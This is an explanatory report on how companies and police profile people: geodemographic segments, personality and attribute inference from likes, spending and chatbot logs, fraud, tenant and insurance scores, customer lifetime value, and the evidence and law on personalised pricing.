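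The company that became Experian brought these methods to Britain. It could use the electoral roll to estimate how many people in a postcode lived alone and how recently residents had arrived. First names gave a fairly good estimate of age because they go in and out of fashion. Family names helped to identify a type called "Asian Enterprise", because prosperous Indian families tended to have different surnames from poorer migrants from rural areas.

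Webber has defended using names to infer ethnicity. In Decision Marketing's *Brands risk being racist by ignoring ethnic groups*, he asks whether it would be racist for an airline to advertise flights to Poland to people with Polish names. He thinks it is less respectful to send sausage offers to Jewish and Muslim families. His argument is reasonable for these offers, but the inferred ethnicity stays in the classification when a client uses it for something else, such as credit or insurance.

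The smallest US postal area, the ZIP+4, has 10 to 12 homes, and McManus reports that two of them may not fit the area's overall type. Around 2000, Claritas and Acxiom, a large data broker, therefore began to classify each household separately. Their competitor MapInfo refused, arguing that anything finer than a ZIP+4 was unstable and prone to error.

To describe a household, a broker matches records from different sources by name and address, email address, or an identifier in a phone or browser. It estimates missing details using data about people who seem similar. The sources can include loyalty cards, magazine subscriptions, property registers and visits to websites. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, obtained an Experian presentation that listed school exam results, energy use, and data from a pregnancy website and a property portal among Mosaic's sources (*Police use Experian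 Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions*, 2018). According to CACI's *Acorn explained*, the company buys rental and land registry data and sells a household version of Acorn.

Such data is most useful to companies that know little about their customers. Webber estimated that a phone company or a shop with a loyalty card might collect 500 to 1,000 useful items about each customer in a year, while a pension provider might collect one.

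The most detailed official account of the American trade, though now old, is *Data Brokers* (2014), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report on nine companies. One of them had 3,000 segments for nearly every US consumer. Two segments, "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", contained many Latino and African American people with low incomes. Others concerned health. The FTC noted that a shop could use a "Diabetes Interest" segment to offer discounts on sugar-free food, while an insurer could use it to classify the same people as high risks.

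Sensitive segments have persisted. In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against the broker Mobilewalla, which it had accused of using phone locations to build audiences such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. Some brokers also infer personality from online behaviour, and shops can use segments when setting individual prices.

### How well do the labels fit?

A pattern among areas may not hold for the people in them. Assuming that it does is known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose a company that delivers meal kits compares two districts:

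| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Student households | 200 | 600 |
| Student subscribers | 20 (10%) | 180 (30%) |
| Other households | 800 | 400 |
| Other subscribers | 160 (20%) | 200 (50%) |
| All subscribers | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |

Students subscribe to meal kits less often than their neighbours in both districts. But South has more students and more subscribers, so the company may wrongly conclude that students like meal kits. South may have more subscribers because it is closer to the kitchen and gets fresher food. The company would pick the wrong people if it sent offers to students everywhere. Sending them to everyone in South would work well, so a segment can be useful even to a marketer who misunderstands it.

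Even a good segment contains very different people. In Webber's figures for Liverpool in 1971, 6.8% of professionals and managers on inner-city council estates were unemployed, compared with about 28% of unskilled workers on the same kind of estate. Neighbourhood still added information that occupation didn't, because only about 6% of unskilled workers in leafy suburbs were unemployed. The figures don't show whether the neighbourhood affected people's chances of finding work or people without work moved to certain neighbourhoods.

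Webber also objects that critics hold neighbourhoods to an unfair standard, because people in the same income bracket also differ a great deal in how much they save and what they buy. He cites research from the 1980s in which neighbourhood type separated buyers from non-buyers about as well, on average, as age, income or education did. This is weak evidence, because the research was unpublished and came from the launch of a marketing product.

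*Predicting Participation in Higher Education*, an independent comparison, tested two classifications against a regression model at predicting the share of an area's 18- and 19-year-olds who were studying full time. Singleton takes it as evidence that classifications perform well against more complex models. The outcome was a rate for an area, so the comparison doesn't show how often the prediction would be right for a particular teenager.

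Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, tested the segments that brokers sell to online advertisers. In three field tests covering more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers, they compared the labels given to individual users with independent information about those users. On average, the brokers identified men correctly only about 42% of the time. Depending on the test, buying a broker's audience raised the chance of reaching someone with a single desired trait by between 0% and 77% compared with choosing users at random. Because the data costs extra, it was often not worth buying except for expensive advertising space.

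A later study of 15 brokers, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), found that wealthier people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. The choice of broker explained almost none of the difference in accuracy. People with less money tend to own fewer devices and leave fewer traces online, so brokers have less data about them.

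Experian tells people who look up their own Mosaic profile that "some things will be right, and some will not!" Such errors need not trouble defenders of segmentation, because a segment only has to do better than sending the same advertisement to everyone. Suppose a garden centre sends 10,000 letters at €0.60 each and earns €40 per sale. If 1% of the recipients buy something, it loses €2,000. If it sends the same number of letters to a segment in which 2% buy, it makes €2,000, even though 98% buy nothing. A broker's fee of €0.25 per address would turn that profit into a loss of €500.

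This is a good defence of a mailing list, where mistakes do little harm because most people who get an unwanted letter throw it away. It doesn't apply to decisions in which a mistake does the person serious harm.

### Mosaic in a police station

Police in Durham, in north-east England, used Mosaic in such a decision. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast whether someone under arrest would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). People rated moderate risk, but not those rated high risk, could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it.

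Statisticians at the University of Cambridge developed HART with the police, using about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It used 34 predictors, most of them about the person's criminal history (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote on the forecast. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026, *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*).

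The first version used the Mosaic code for the person's address as a predictor, so two people with the same record could get different forecasts because they lived in different kinds of street. Big Brother Watch revealed this in April 2018, along with the £25,913 that the force had paid for Mosaic. One of Mosaic's 66 types, "Asian Heritage", described extended families in cheap terraced houses whose employed members were generally in low-paid work. Another, "Disconnected Youth", included typical first names such as Liam and Chelsea.

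The force replied that it had bought Mosaic to understand local communities better and that a custody sergeant always made the final decision. Experian rejected the charge that its categories were crude and said they drew on more than 450 variables, the Law Gazette reported. Using many variables does not resolve the objection, because a detailed description of a street may still be wrong about the person under arrest.

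Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the report, as Big Brother Watch (2019) learned through a freedom of information request. Experian renamed several types, including "Asian Heritage", which became "Large Family Living", and "Disconnected Youth", which became "Youthful Endeavours" but kept the same description.

Removing the code may not have removed its influence. HART's developers had warned that postcodes could create a feedback loop, in which police send more officers to high-risk areas, make more arrests there and train the next model on those arrests. Kent and colleagues warn that a model like HART can still pick up ethnicity through proxies.

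HART was right 62.8% of the time in a test on custody records from 2013, Oswald and colleagues report. It did worse in live use, where its forecasts for people arrested in 2016 and 2017 were right 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.2% for custody officers' forecasts (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, published by Fair Trials, compares this to flipping a coin, which is a little unfair because a blind guess among three categories would be right about a third of the time. But about 49% of the cases used to build HART had a moderate outcome, so if the later cases were similar, an officer who always answered "moderate" would have done nearly as well as the model. These figures are for HART as a whole and don't measure how much the Mosaic code contributed.

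Fair Trials found that HART assessed about 12,200 people more than 22,000 times, and that 3,292 of the assessments were high risk. The force told Thompson that it stopped using HART in September 2020, but Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues say it stopped in 2021. The force said it stopped because of the work needed to keep the model up to date and to meet ethical and legal standards.

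## Can personality and private traits be read from behaviour records?

Lifestyle segments describe people by the habits of households like theirs. Researchers have also tried to infer people's personalities from their own records, such as Facebook likes, card payments or conversations with a chatbot.

Most of them use the five-factor model, which describes personality with five traits. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new things, conscientiousness is being organised and dependable, and extraversion is being outgoing. Agreeableness is warmth towards others, and neuroticism is a tendency to be anxious or easily upset. Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle. Psychologists usually measure the traits by asking people to rate how well statements describe them, so a model that "predicts personality" mostly predicts how people would fill in a questionnaire.

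### Learning from Facebook likes

The best-known early study is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It covered 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their likes through a Facebook app. Most had also taken a personality test. At the time, likes were public by default.

The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 if not. They then condensed the columns into 100 components, each of which combines likes that tend to occur together, and fitted a regression:

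predicted score = a + b₁ × C₁ + b₂ × C₂ + … + b₁₀₀ × C₁₀₀

C₁ is the person's value on the first component, and so on. The method resembles a credit scorecard, but it predicts a questionnaire score instead of a default. To test the model, the researchers fitted it on nine tenths of the people and predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group once.

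The predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or below for the other three traits. Some of the most informative likes had no obvious connection with the trait they predicted, such as liking curly fries, which was a sign of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so avoiding such pages would have done little to hide a user's sexual orientation.

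The study became famous for the claim that its model could tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. This figure is an AUC, which means that in 88% of random pairs of one gay man and one straight man, the model gives the gay man the higher score. But only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, according to their profiles. Among 1,000 such men, a cut-off that catches half of the 43 gay men would also flag about 46 straight men, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. About two thirds of the flagged men would then be straight.

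### What a correlation says about one person

A correlation of 0 means the predictions are no help, and 1 means they match the questionnaire scores perfectly. The table shows what the values in between mean, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Of 100 people predicted to be above average, how many are? | Of 100 people predicted to be in the top tenth, how many are? |
|---|---|---|
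| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 55 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 63 | 27 |
| 0.56 | 69 | 36 |

Suppose a model with a correlation of 0.40 puts Lena, the refrigerator customer, in the most extraverted tenth of the population. There is a 73% chance that a questionnaire would not put her there, so an employer who relied on the prediction would probably be wrong about her. An advertiser looking for very extraverted people would still find nearly three times as many by using the model as by picking people at random. With a correlation of 0.15, the advertiser would find only 1.5 times as many.

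The highest figure in the table comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which used a sample of 86,220 volunteers. Predictions from likes had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a relative and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes, so a spouse was still typically more accurate than the computer.

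The comparison somewhat favoured the computer, because the researchers had trained it to reproduce questionnaire scores but had not trained the friends. However, the computer also predicted things such as substance use and physical health better than the friends did. For some of these, its predictions were even more accurate than those based on the person's own questionnaire.

Researchers can infer much less about personality from bank records. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?* (Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, 2019) matched two million payments by 2,193 users of a British money app with their survey answers. It sorted the payments into 279 categories and measured the share of each person's spending in each category. Extraverts spent more on dining and drinking, people high in openness spent more on flights, and conscientious people put more into savings.

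The average correlation for the five traits was only 0.15. The model did better on materialism, at 0.33, which relates more directly to spending. Across all the traits in the study, including materialism and self-control, the average correlation was 0.19 using spending, compared with 0.11 using only age and gender. The figures may be low partly because much of people's money goes on bills, groceries and other family members. The survey also had only two questions per trait, which made the measurements noisy, but correcting for this raised the five-trait average only to 0.21.

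### Do matched advertisements sell more?

Knowing that someone is an introvert is of little use to an advertiser unless introverts and extraverts respond to different advertisements. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether they do in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, using three real Facebook campaigns. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by likes associated with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts.

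The largest campaign was for a British beauty retailer. It reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. These are the purchases per 100,000 women reached:

| | Advertisement for introverts | Advertisement for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted audience | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted audience | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, but no more likely to click. Matching produced about one extra sale for every 19,000 women reached. That can be worthwhile when a matched advertisement costs no more than an unmatched one, but the effect is far too small to amount to controlling what people do.

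In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matching made people 1.31 times as likely to install it, mainly because of the effect on people low in openness. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to people whose likes suggested they were introverted. A calmer text did slightly better than the company's usual one, with 0.37% installing the game instead of 0.32%. There was no extraverted group for comparison, so the calmer text may have worked better regardless of personality, although the researchers report further analyses that point against this.

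Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. The researchers chose the audience, but Facebook's software selected which members saw each advertisement, favouring those it predicted would respond. Within the introverted audience, for instance, it might have shown one advertisement mostly to women who often shop online and the other mostly to women who rarely do. The difference in sales would then come from the women's shopping habits, not the wording. Matz and colleagues had adjusted for age, but they couldn't adjust for all the other information Facebook had about people.

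*Reply to Eckles et al* accepts that the software that picks an advertisement's viewers can spoil a field study, but considers it highly unlikely to explain the original results. The pattern in the table gives this view some support, because the software would have had to favour one advertisement among introverts and the other among extraverts. That is still possible, since it picks viewers separately for each advertisement and audience. Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that even the tools platforms offer for comparing advertisements show each advertisement to a different mix of users. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to assign people to advertisements at random and then compare everyone assigned, including those who never saw an advertisement.

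In a second dispute, Sharp and colleagues argued that the findings refute the effectiveness of psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this argument in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

Language models have since made it easy to write a different message for every recipient. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes mixed evidence on whether this helps. In some studies, messages tailored to personality or values beat generic ones, and GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Other large studies found that tailoring added little to a good generic message.

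### Cambridge Analytica

In 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had used Facebook data to build personality profiles of American voters. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, who paid people to take a personality test through an app. According to the FTC, about 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, which also collected data on at least 50 million of their Facebook friends. Kogan's company predicted personality scores from likes, and Cambridge Analytica matched the scores to voter records. The FTC ruled in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users, who had been told the app would not collect their names.

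Kosinski, whose research had made the method well known, never worked for Cambridge Analytica, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, his employer.

In 2020, after a long investigation, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, found that Cambridge Analytica and its parent company had mostly used ordinary, widely available methods and had bought much of their data from commercial suppliers. The company advertised that it held 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought was probably an exaggeration. Internal messages showed that some of its own staff doubted the accuracy of the predictions. Apart from some early enquiries, the regulator found no evidence that the company had worked on the Brexit referendum.

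These investigations established that the company took people's data by deception and built profiles from it. They didn't measure whether the profiles changed anyone's vote. The correlations above and the small effects in the beauty campaign give reason to doubt that the profiles changed many votes.

### What language models infer from text

Kosinski's method needs data from thousands of people who have both shared their likes and taken a personality test. A language model can guess someone's personality from their posts without being trained on such data. In research summarised in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 using Facebook posts. Older methods had done about as well. A pooled analysis of earlier social media studies, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found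 average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait. Language models therefore mainly made personality prediction cheaper and more convenient.

The results were weaker for speech. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested three language models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and found that the models had limited ability to infer personality traits. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate.

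Chatbot histories might be more promising, because people tell chatbots a great deal. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels of each trait. The model beat guessing in several cases. It did best on extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where its accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline, which would mean 48% accuracy if guessing is right a third of the time. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached 60% for some traits.

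Language models are much better at inferring facts such as where someone lives. *SPARC* (2026) describes a study in which Staab and colleagues (2024) gave models 520 real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The guesses were checked against labels from people who had studied the profiles, so the figure applies to users who left clues that a careful reader could find.

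Income can also be partly predicted from Facebook likes and posts. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) studied 2,623 Americans in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income.

The most direct comparison of old and new methods on chat logs is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or religion. They then asked the language model Llama 3.3 to infer each person's country, gender and age group. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A high score means that a method finds most of the people with a trait and is usually right when it assigns that trait to someone.

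| | Always the most common answer | Older machine-learning method | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model's big advantage over the older method was in identifying people's country, where some of the clues were easy. The most obvious was that Brazilians write in Portuguese. The model was barely better at estimating age.

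The model's errors followed stereotypes. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It correctly classified only about half of the Pakistanis, and it often mislabelled people who wrote fluent English as American or British. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group. Such a model therefore reduces the privacy of people who fit the stereotypes and may give others a false profile without their knowledge.

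For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella could also compare chats with web searches. Google searches were better for inferring income (0.62 against 0.56), and chats were better for inferring education and voting preference. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may well infer all of these traits better.

### Lenders, insurers and employers

Gladstone and colleagues warn that firms could use spending records to find people with little self-control and advertise gambling to them, but they don't report a firm that does this. There are few well-documented cases of companies using inferred personality to make decisions about individuals.

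In 2016 Admiral, a British car insurer, planned to offer discounts to young drivers whose Facebook posts suggested that they were conscientious, for example because they wrote in short sentences and used lists. Facebook blocked the plan just before the launch because its rules did not allow companies to use its data in this way. The EU's ban on social scoring, which covers inferred personality characteristics, might now also apply to such a scheme there.

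In lending, there is better evidence for asking people directly than for inferring their traits from behaviour records. Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi (2017) found that a psychometric questionnaire, tried on small-business owners by a bank in Peru, could help the bank lend to people with no credit history without taking on more risk. This supports using questionnaires, but it doesn't show that a lender could get the same information from someone's posts or payments.

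Several companies sell employers personality estimates based on CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Rhea and colleagues (2022) audited two of these products, Crystal and Humantic AI. Crystal often gave the same CV different personality scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text.

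## How do companies rate customers' trustworthiness and value?

Companies also score how people behave as customers, for example whether they are polite to a driver, pay with their own card or are likely to stay. *The Scoring of America* (Dixon and Gellman, 2014), a report for the American research group World Privacy Forum, listed dozens of such scores. The Los Angeles Times article *Data compilers’ secret scores have consumers pegged* (2014) highlighted a job security score that was said to predict future income and a health risk score that estimated a person's medical costs. "Churn scores" predicted which customers would leave their bank or phone company.

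Dixon and Gellman objected mainly to the scores' secrecy. Credit scores had been secret for decades until a change in US law gave consumers access to them, and Dixon and Gellman wanted the newer scores to face similar scrutiny. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2019, a speaker cited Dixon's point that most consumer scores still had no protections like those for credit scores. Since then, most changes have each addressed one use of scores, through a tenants' lawsuit, an order against a carmaker and state laws on prices.

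### Ratings between strangers

After an Uber ride, the passenger and the driver can rate each other from one to five stars. Uber averages a person's last 500 ratings. Riders can look up their own average and how many ratings they have received at each star level, but not who gave them.

Uber can remove drivers whose average falls below a local minimum, and since 2019 it has also removed some American riders with very low ratings. Suppose the minimum is 4.6. A driver who gets five stars from nine passengers in ten and one star from the tenth would just meet it, while a driver who gets four stars from everyone would fall far below it, though most people would call four out of five a good mark. A single one-star rating hurts newcomers most, because it cuts the average to 4.2 for someone with four five-star ratings but only to 4.99 for someone with 499 of them.

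Most ratings on platforms such as Airbnb and eBay are very high. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found in 2015 that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars. Ratings are high partly because platforms remove the people with the worst ratings, and because many customers would rather leave no rating than a bad one, especially after meeting the person. On eBay, Nosko and Tadelis found that the median seller had 100% positive feedback. They could better distinguish good sellers from bad ones when they also counted the buyers who left no feedback.

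Some people also fear getting a bad rating in return for giving one. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative feedback, and since 2014 Airbnb has hidden each review until both sides have written one or the deadline has passed. An experiment by Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz found that Airbnb's change reduced retaliation but hardly changed average ratings. Fear of retaliation therefore can't explain most of the bunching of ratings on Airbnb.

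Even inflated ratings seem to help strangers trade. Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established eBay dealer sell matching batches of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his record. This shows that buyers value a good reputation, but it doesn't show that ratings are accurate enough to justify banning someone from a platform.

### Fraud and returns

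When Lena orders her refrigerator, the shop or its payment company also estimates the chance that she is using a stolen card. The estimate typically uses the device, its location, the age of her account, the number of cards tried in the past hour and whether the delivery address matches the one her bank has. If Lena forgot to tell her bank that she moved, the addresses won't match, and her move could count against her again. Stripe, a large payment company, gives each card payment a risk score from 0 to 99 and blocks those at 75 or above unless the shop changes the setting.

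Shops have good reason to be strict. If the refrigerator sells for €500 and costs the shop €450, a genuine order earns €50, while a fraudulent one loses €450 because the bank takes the payment back. Nine genuine orders make up for one fraud, so the shop breaks even at a fraud risk of 10%. When the risk is slightly higher, refusing saves money on average, although almost nine in ten of the people refused are honest. A shop selling downloads, which cost almost nothing to supply, can accept much riskier orders.

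Identity scores, which estimate whether people are who they claim to be, can go wrong in a similar way. Someone who has recently married or had their identity stolen may get a very low score and struggle to open a bank account.

Customers refused by a fraud check often learn only that their payment failed. Fraud-scoring firms argue that thieves would use more detail to get around the checks. That is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, but it doesn't justify hiding the underlying data from the customers it describes. In 2019 the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill obtained her file from Sift, a company that scores customers for online businesses. The file had more than 400 pages and included her messages to Airbnb hosts and years-old takeaway orders.

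Returns scores work on the same principle. The Retail Equation, an American firm, analyses how often people return goods, how much the goods are worth and whether there is a receipt, then advises shops to accept the return, warn the customer or refuse. In 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* described a man who returned three phone cases to the electronics chain Best Buy and learned that he could not return anything else for a year. Shoppers can ask The Retail Equation for a list of their recorded returns. Shops lose money to people who return stolen goods or wear a dress once and bring it back, but someone who bought three cases to see which one fitted can have a similar record.

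### Tenants and job applicants

SafeRent, an American tenant-screening company, sells landlords a score for each applicant, based on records such as credit history and evictions. In 2021 a management company in Massachusetts turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, because of her screening result. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals. In 2022 she and others sued SafeRent.

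Their main argument was that the score ignored the vouchers. According to the tenants' lawyers, Cohen Milstein, public housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At 73%, the authority pays $1,460 of a $2,000 rent and the tenant pays $540. A tenant with old debts is more likely to manage $540 than $2,000, so a score that ignores the voucher probably overstates the landlord's risk. The lawyers also argued that the scores disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. Under US housing law, a practice with that effect can be illegal even if nobody intended it.

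SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decision, much as SCHUFA had told OQ that its business partners did. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the US Justice Department supported the tenants' view that SafeRent could still be liable because its algorithm affects who gets housing. The judge refused to dismiss those claims.

The two sides settled for $2.275 million, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the deal in its *Final Approval Order* (2024). According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), for five years SafeRent can't give landlords a score or a recommendation to accept or decline an applicant unless they certify that the applicant has no housing voucher. SafeRent can still score people without vouchers. Because the case never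 went to trial, no court decided whether the score discriminated.

American employers can check an applicant's credit too, if the applicant agrees in writing. Credit bureaus send employers a version of the credit report that lists debts and late payments but has no score. An employer who plans to reject someone because of the report must first give them a copy, so job applicants can find out more than refused online shoppers usually can.

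There is little evidence that credit checks on job applicants help employers. Bernerth and colleagues (2012) found that employees with better credit scores got somewhat better performance ratings, but they found no link between credit scores and misconduct at work, which many employers say they want to prevent. At least ten US states restrict the practice. These restrictions may have an unwelcome side effect. Bartik and Nelson found that they made it harder for Black applicants to find jobs, possibly because employers without credit reports relied on cruder signals.

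### Insurance scores and driving data

Many American insurers use credit records to predict how much a customer will claim. FICO's insurance score uses the same kinds of information as its lending score, but gives slightly more weight to payment history (40%) and less to the mix of credit types (5%). An insurer that charges more because of a credit report must tell the customer, who can then get a copy of the report but often not the insurance score.

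Insurers argue that credit-based insurance scores match prices more closely to risk, so that careful drivers don't subsidise people who claim more. In 2007 the FTC found that the scores do predict car insurance claims. It is less clear why they do, and the resulting prices can look perverse. In 2015 Consumer Reports found that single drivers in Florida with a clean driving record and poor credit paid on average $1,552 a year more than similar drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not allow credit-based pricing of car insurance.

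Driving scores use more relevant evidence. A device in the car, or a phone app, records speed, mileage, time of day and sudden braking, and a model uses these to calculate a score or a discount. Progressive, a large American insurer, counts braking as hard when a car slows by at least seven miles per hour in one second. The device doesn't record whether the driver braked hard because they had been looking at a phone or because a child had run into the road.

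Drivers who sign up for monitoring with their insurer know about it, but Kenn Dahl did not know that his driving was being tracked. When his insurance went up by 21% in 2022, an agent told him that a report from the data broker LexisNexis was one reason. The report used data from General Motors (GM), which made his Chevrolet, and listed any speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration on each of 640 trips, according to Hill's 2024 article in the *New York Times*.

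The FTC accused GM of using a misleading enrolment process for its OnStar connected-car service and Smart Driver feature, and of collecting driving data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, drivers often did not know they had enrolled or that the data would reach agencies used by insurers. GM agreed to a settlement in January 2025, and the FTC made it final a year later. Fortune (2025) reports that GM may not give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, even if a driver agrees. For 20 years, GM needs explicit consent before selling data on driving habits. The order binds only GM, and insurers can still run their own monitoring schemes.

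### What is a customer worth?

Many companies estimate customer lifetime value, the total profit they expect from a person, in today's money. Suppose a customer brings in a profit of m at the start of each year and the chance of keeping them for another year is always r. The company values money a year from now less than money today, so it divides next year's profit by 1 + d, where d is its discount rate:

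lifetime value = m + m × r ÷ (1 + d) + m × r² ÷ (1 + d)² + … = m × (1 + d) ÷ (1 + d − r)

Say a phone company earns €100 a year from each of two customers and uses a discount rate of 10%. Anna has an 80% chance of staying each year, so she is worth 100 × 1.1 ÷ (1.1 − 0.8), or €367. Ben has a 60% chance, so he is worth €220. A churn score estimates the chance that a customer will leave, which is 20% for Anna and 40% for Ben. Real models estimate a customer's yearly earnings for the company and chance of staying from purchases, complaints, service calls and returns, and let both change over time.

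The company can use these figures to decide whose call to answer first and who gets a discount. If a one-off payment of €50 made Ben as loyal as Anna, it would add €147 to his value. Offering Anna the same €50 would gain the company little, because she will probably stay anyway, so the more loyal customer ends up paying more. British regulators considered this unfair in home and car insurance, and since January 2022 they have barred insurers from quoting existing customers a higher renewal price than they would offer an equivalent new customer.

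Customers rarely see these scores. According to American Banker's *Consumer Profitability Scores*, Experian sold a profitability score based on hundreds of sources, and the World Privacy Forum worried that companies could use such scores as unregulated substitutes for credit scores. California's privacy law, in force since 2020, partly addresses that concern by letting residents ask larger companies for the profiles inferred about them, but no federal law gives Americans a general right to see their churn or profitability scores.

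### Personal prices

Some companies may use personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Critics and lawmakers call this surveillance pricing. It differs from ordinary dynamic pricing, such as when an airline raises a fare for everybody as the plane fills up.

In January 2025 the FTC published the first findings of a study of firms that supply retailers with pricing tools. Its staff had examined documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. These firms had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothes shops, and their tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history, abandoned shopping carts and even mouse movements. The staff gave only hypothetical examples, to protect trade secrets. In one, a website identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. Some parents would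 spend more as a result, although the price of each thermometer would be the same for every shopper.

The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that companies can set personal prices than that they often do. Two of the five commissioners voted against releasing it. One of them, Ferguson, objected in his dissent that the staff had not yet established the effects on prices, which was the purpose of the study.

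Smalley (2026) notes in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that public evidence of such pricing is still limited. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle claims by Californian prosecutors that it showed shoppers lower prices in the car park than in the shop. A San Francisco news outlet found that hotel booking sites charged more for the same New York rooms when a browser appeared to be in San Francisco. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone battery was low. The supermarket chain Kroger denies using personal data to set prices.

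Better evidence may come from the companies themselves. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices. The orders also cover how the ride-hailing and delivery companies set workers' pay. The companies have 45 days to answer, and the FTC has not accused any of them of breaking the law.

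Whether shoppers lose from personal prices depends on the price they would otherwise see. Suppose 50 customers would pay up to $10 for a product and 50 others up to $6. If each unit costs the shop $4, the most profitable single price is $10, which earns $300, compared with $200 at $6. Personal prices would let the customers who won't pay $10 buy the product too, and nobody would pay more. If each unit costs only $1, the most profitable single price is $6, which earns $500, compared with $450 at $10. Personal prices would then make half the customers pay up to $4 more, and only the shop would benefit.

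Dubé and Misra (2023) tested personalized prices with business customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. They estimated that these prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would be worse off because the rest would lose more than the majority gained.

### Pricing laws in late 2026

No US federal law bans surveillance pricing. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy based on its power to act against deception, and admitted that Congress had not authorised it to ban personalised prices in all circumstances (InfoLawGroup, *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, 2026). If a price depends on consumers' data when they would expect it not to, the FTC wants companies to disclose this and explain the basis, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

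Several states and cities have gone further, and the EU has had a disclosure rule since 2022.

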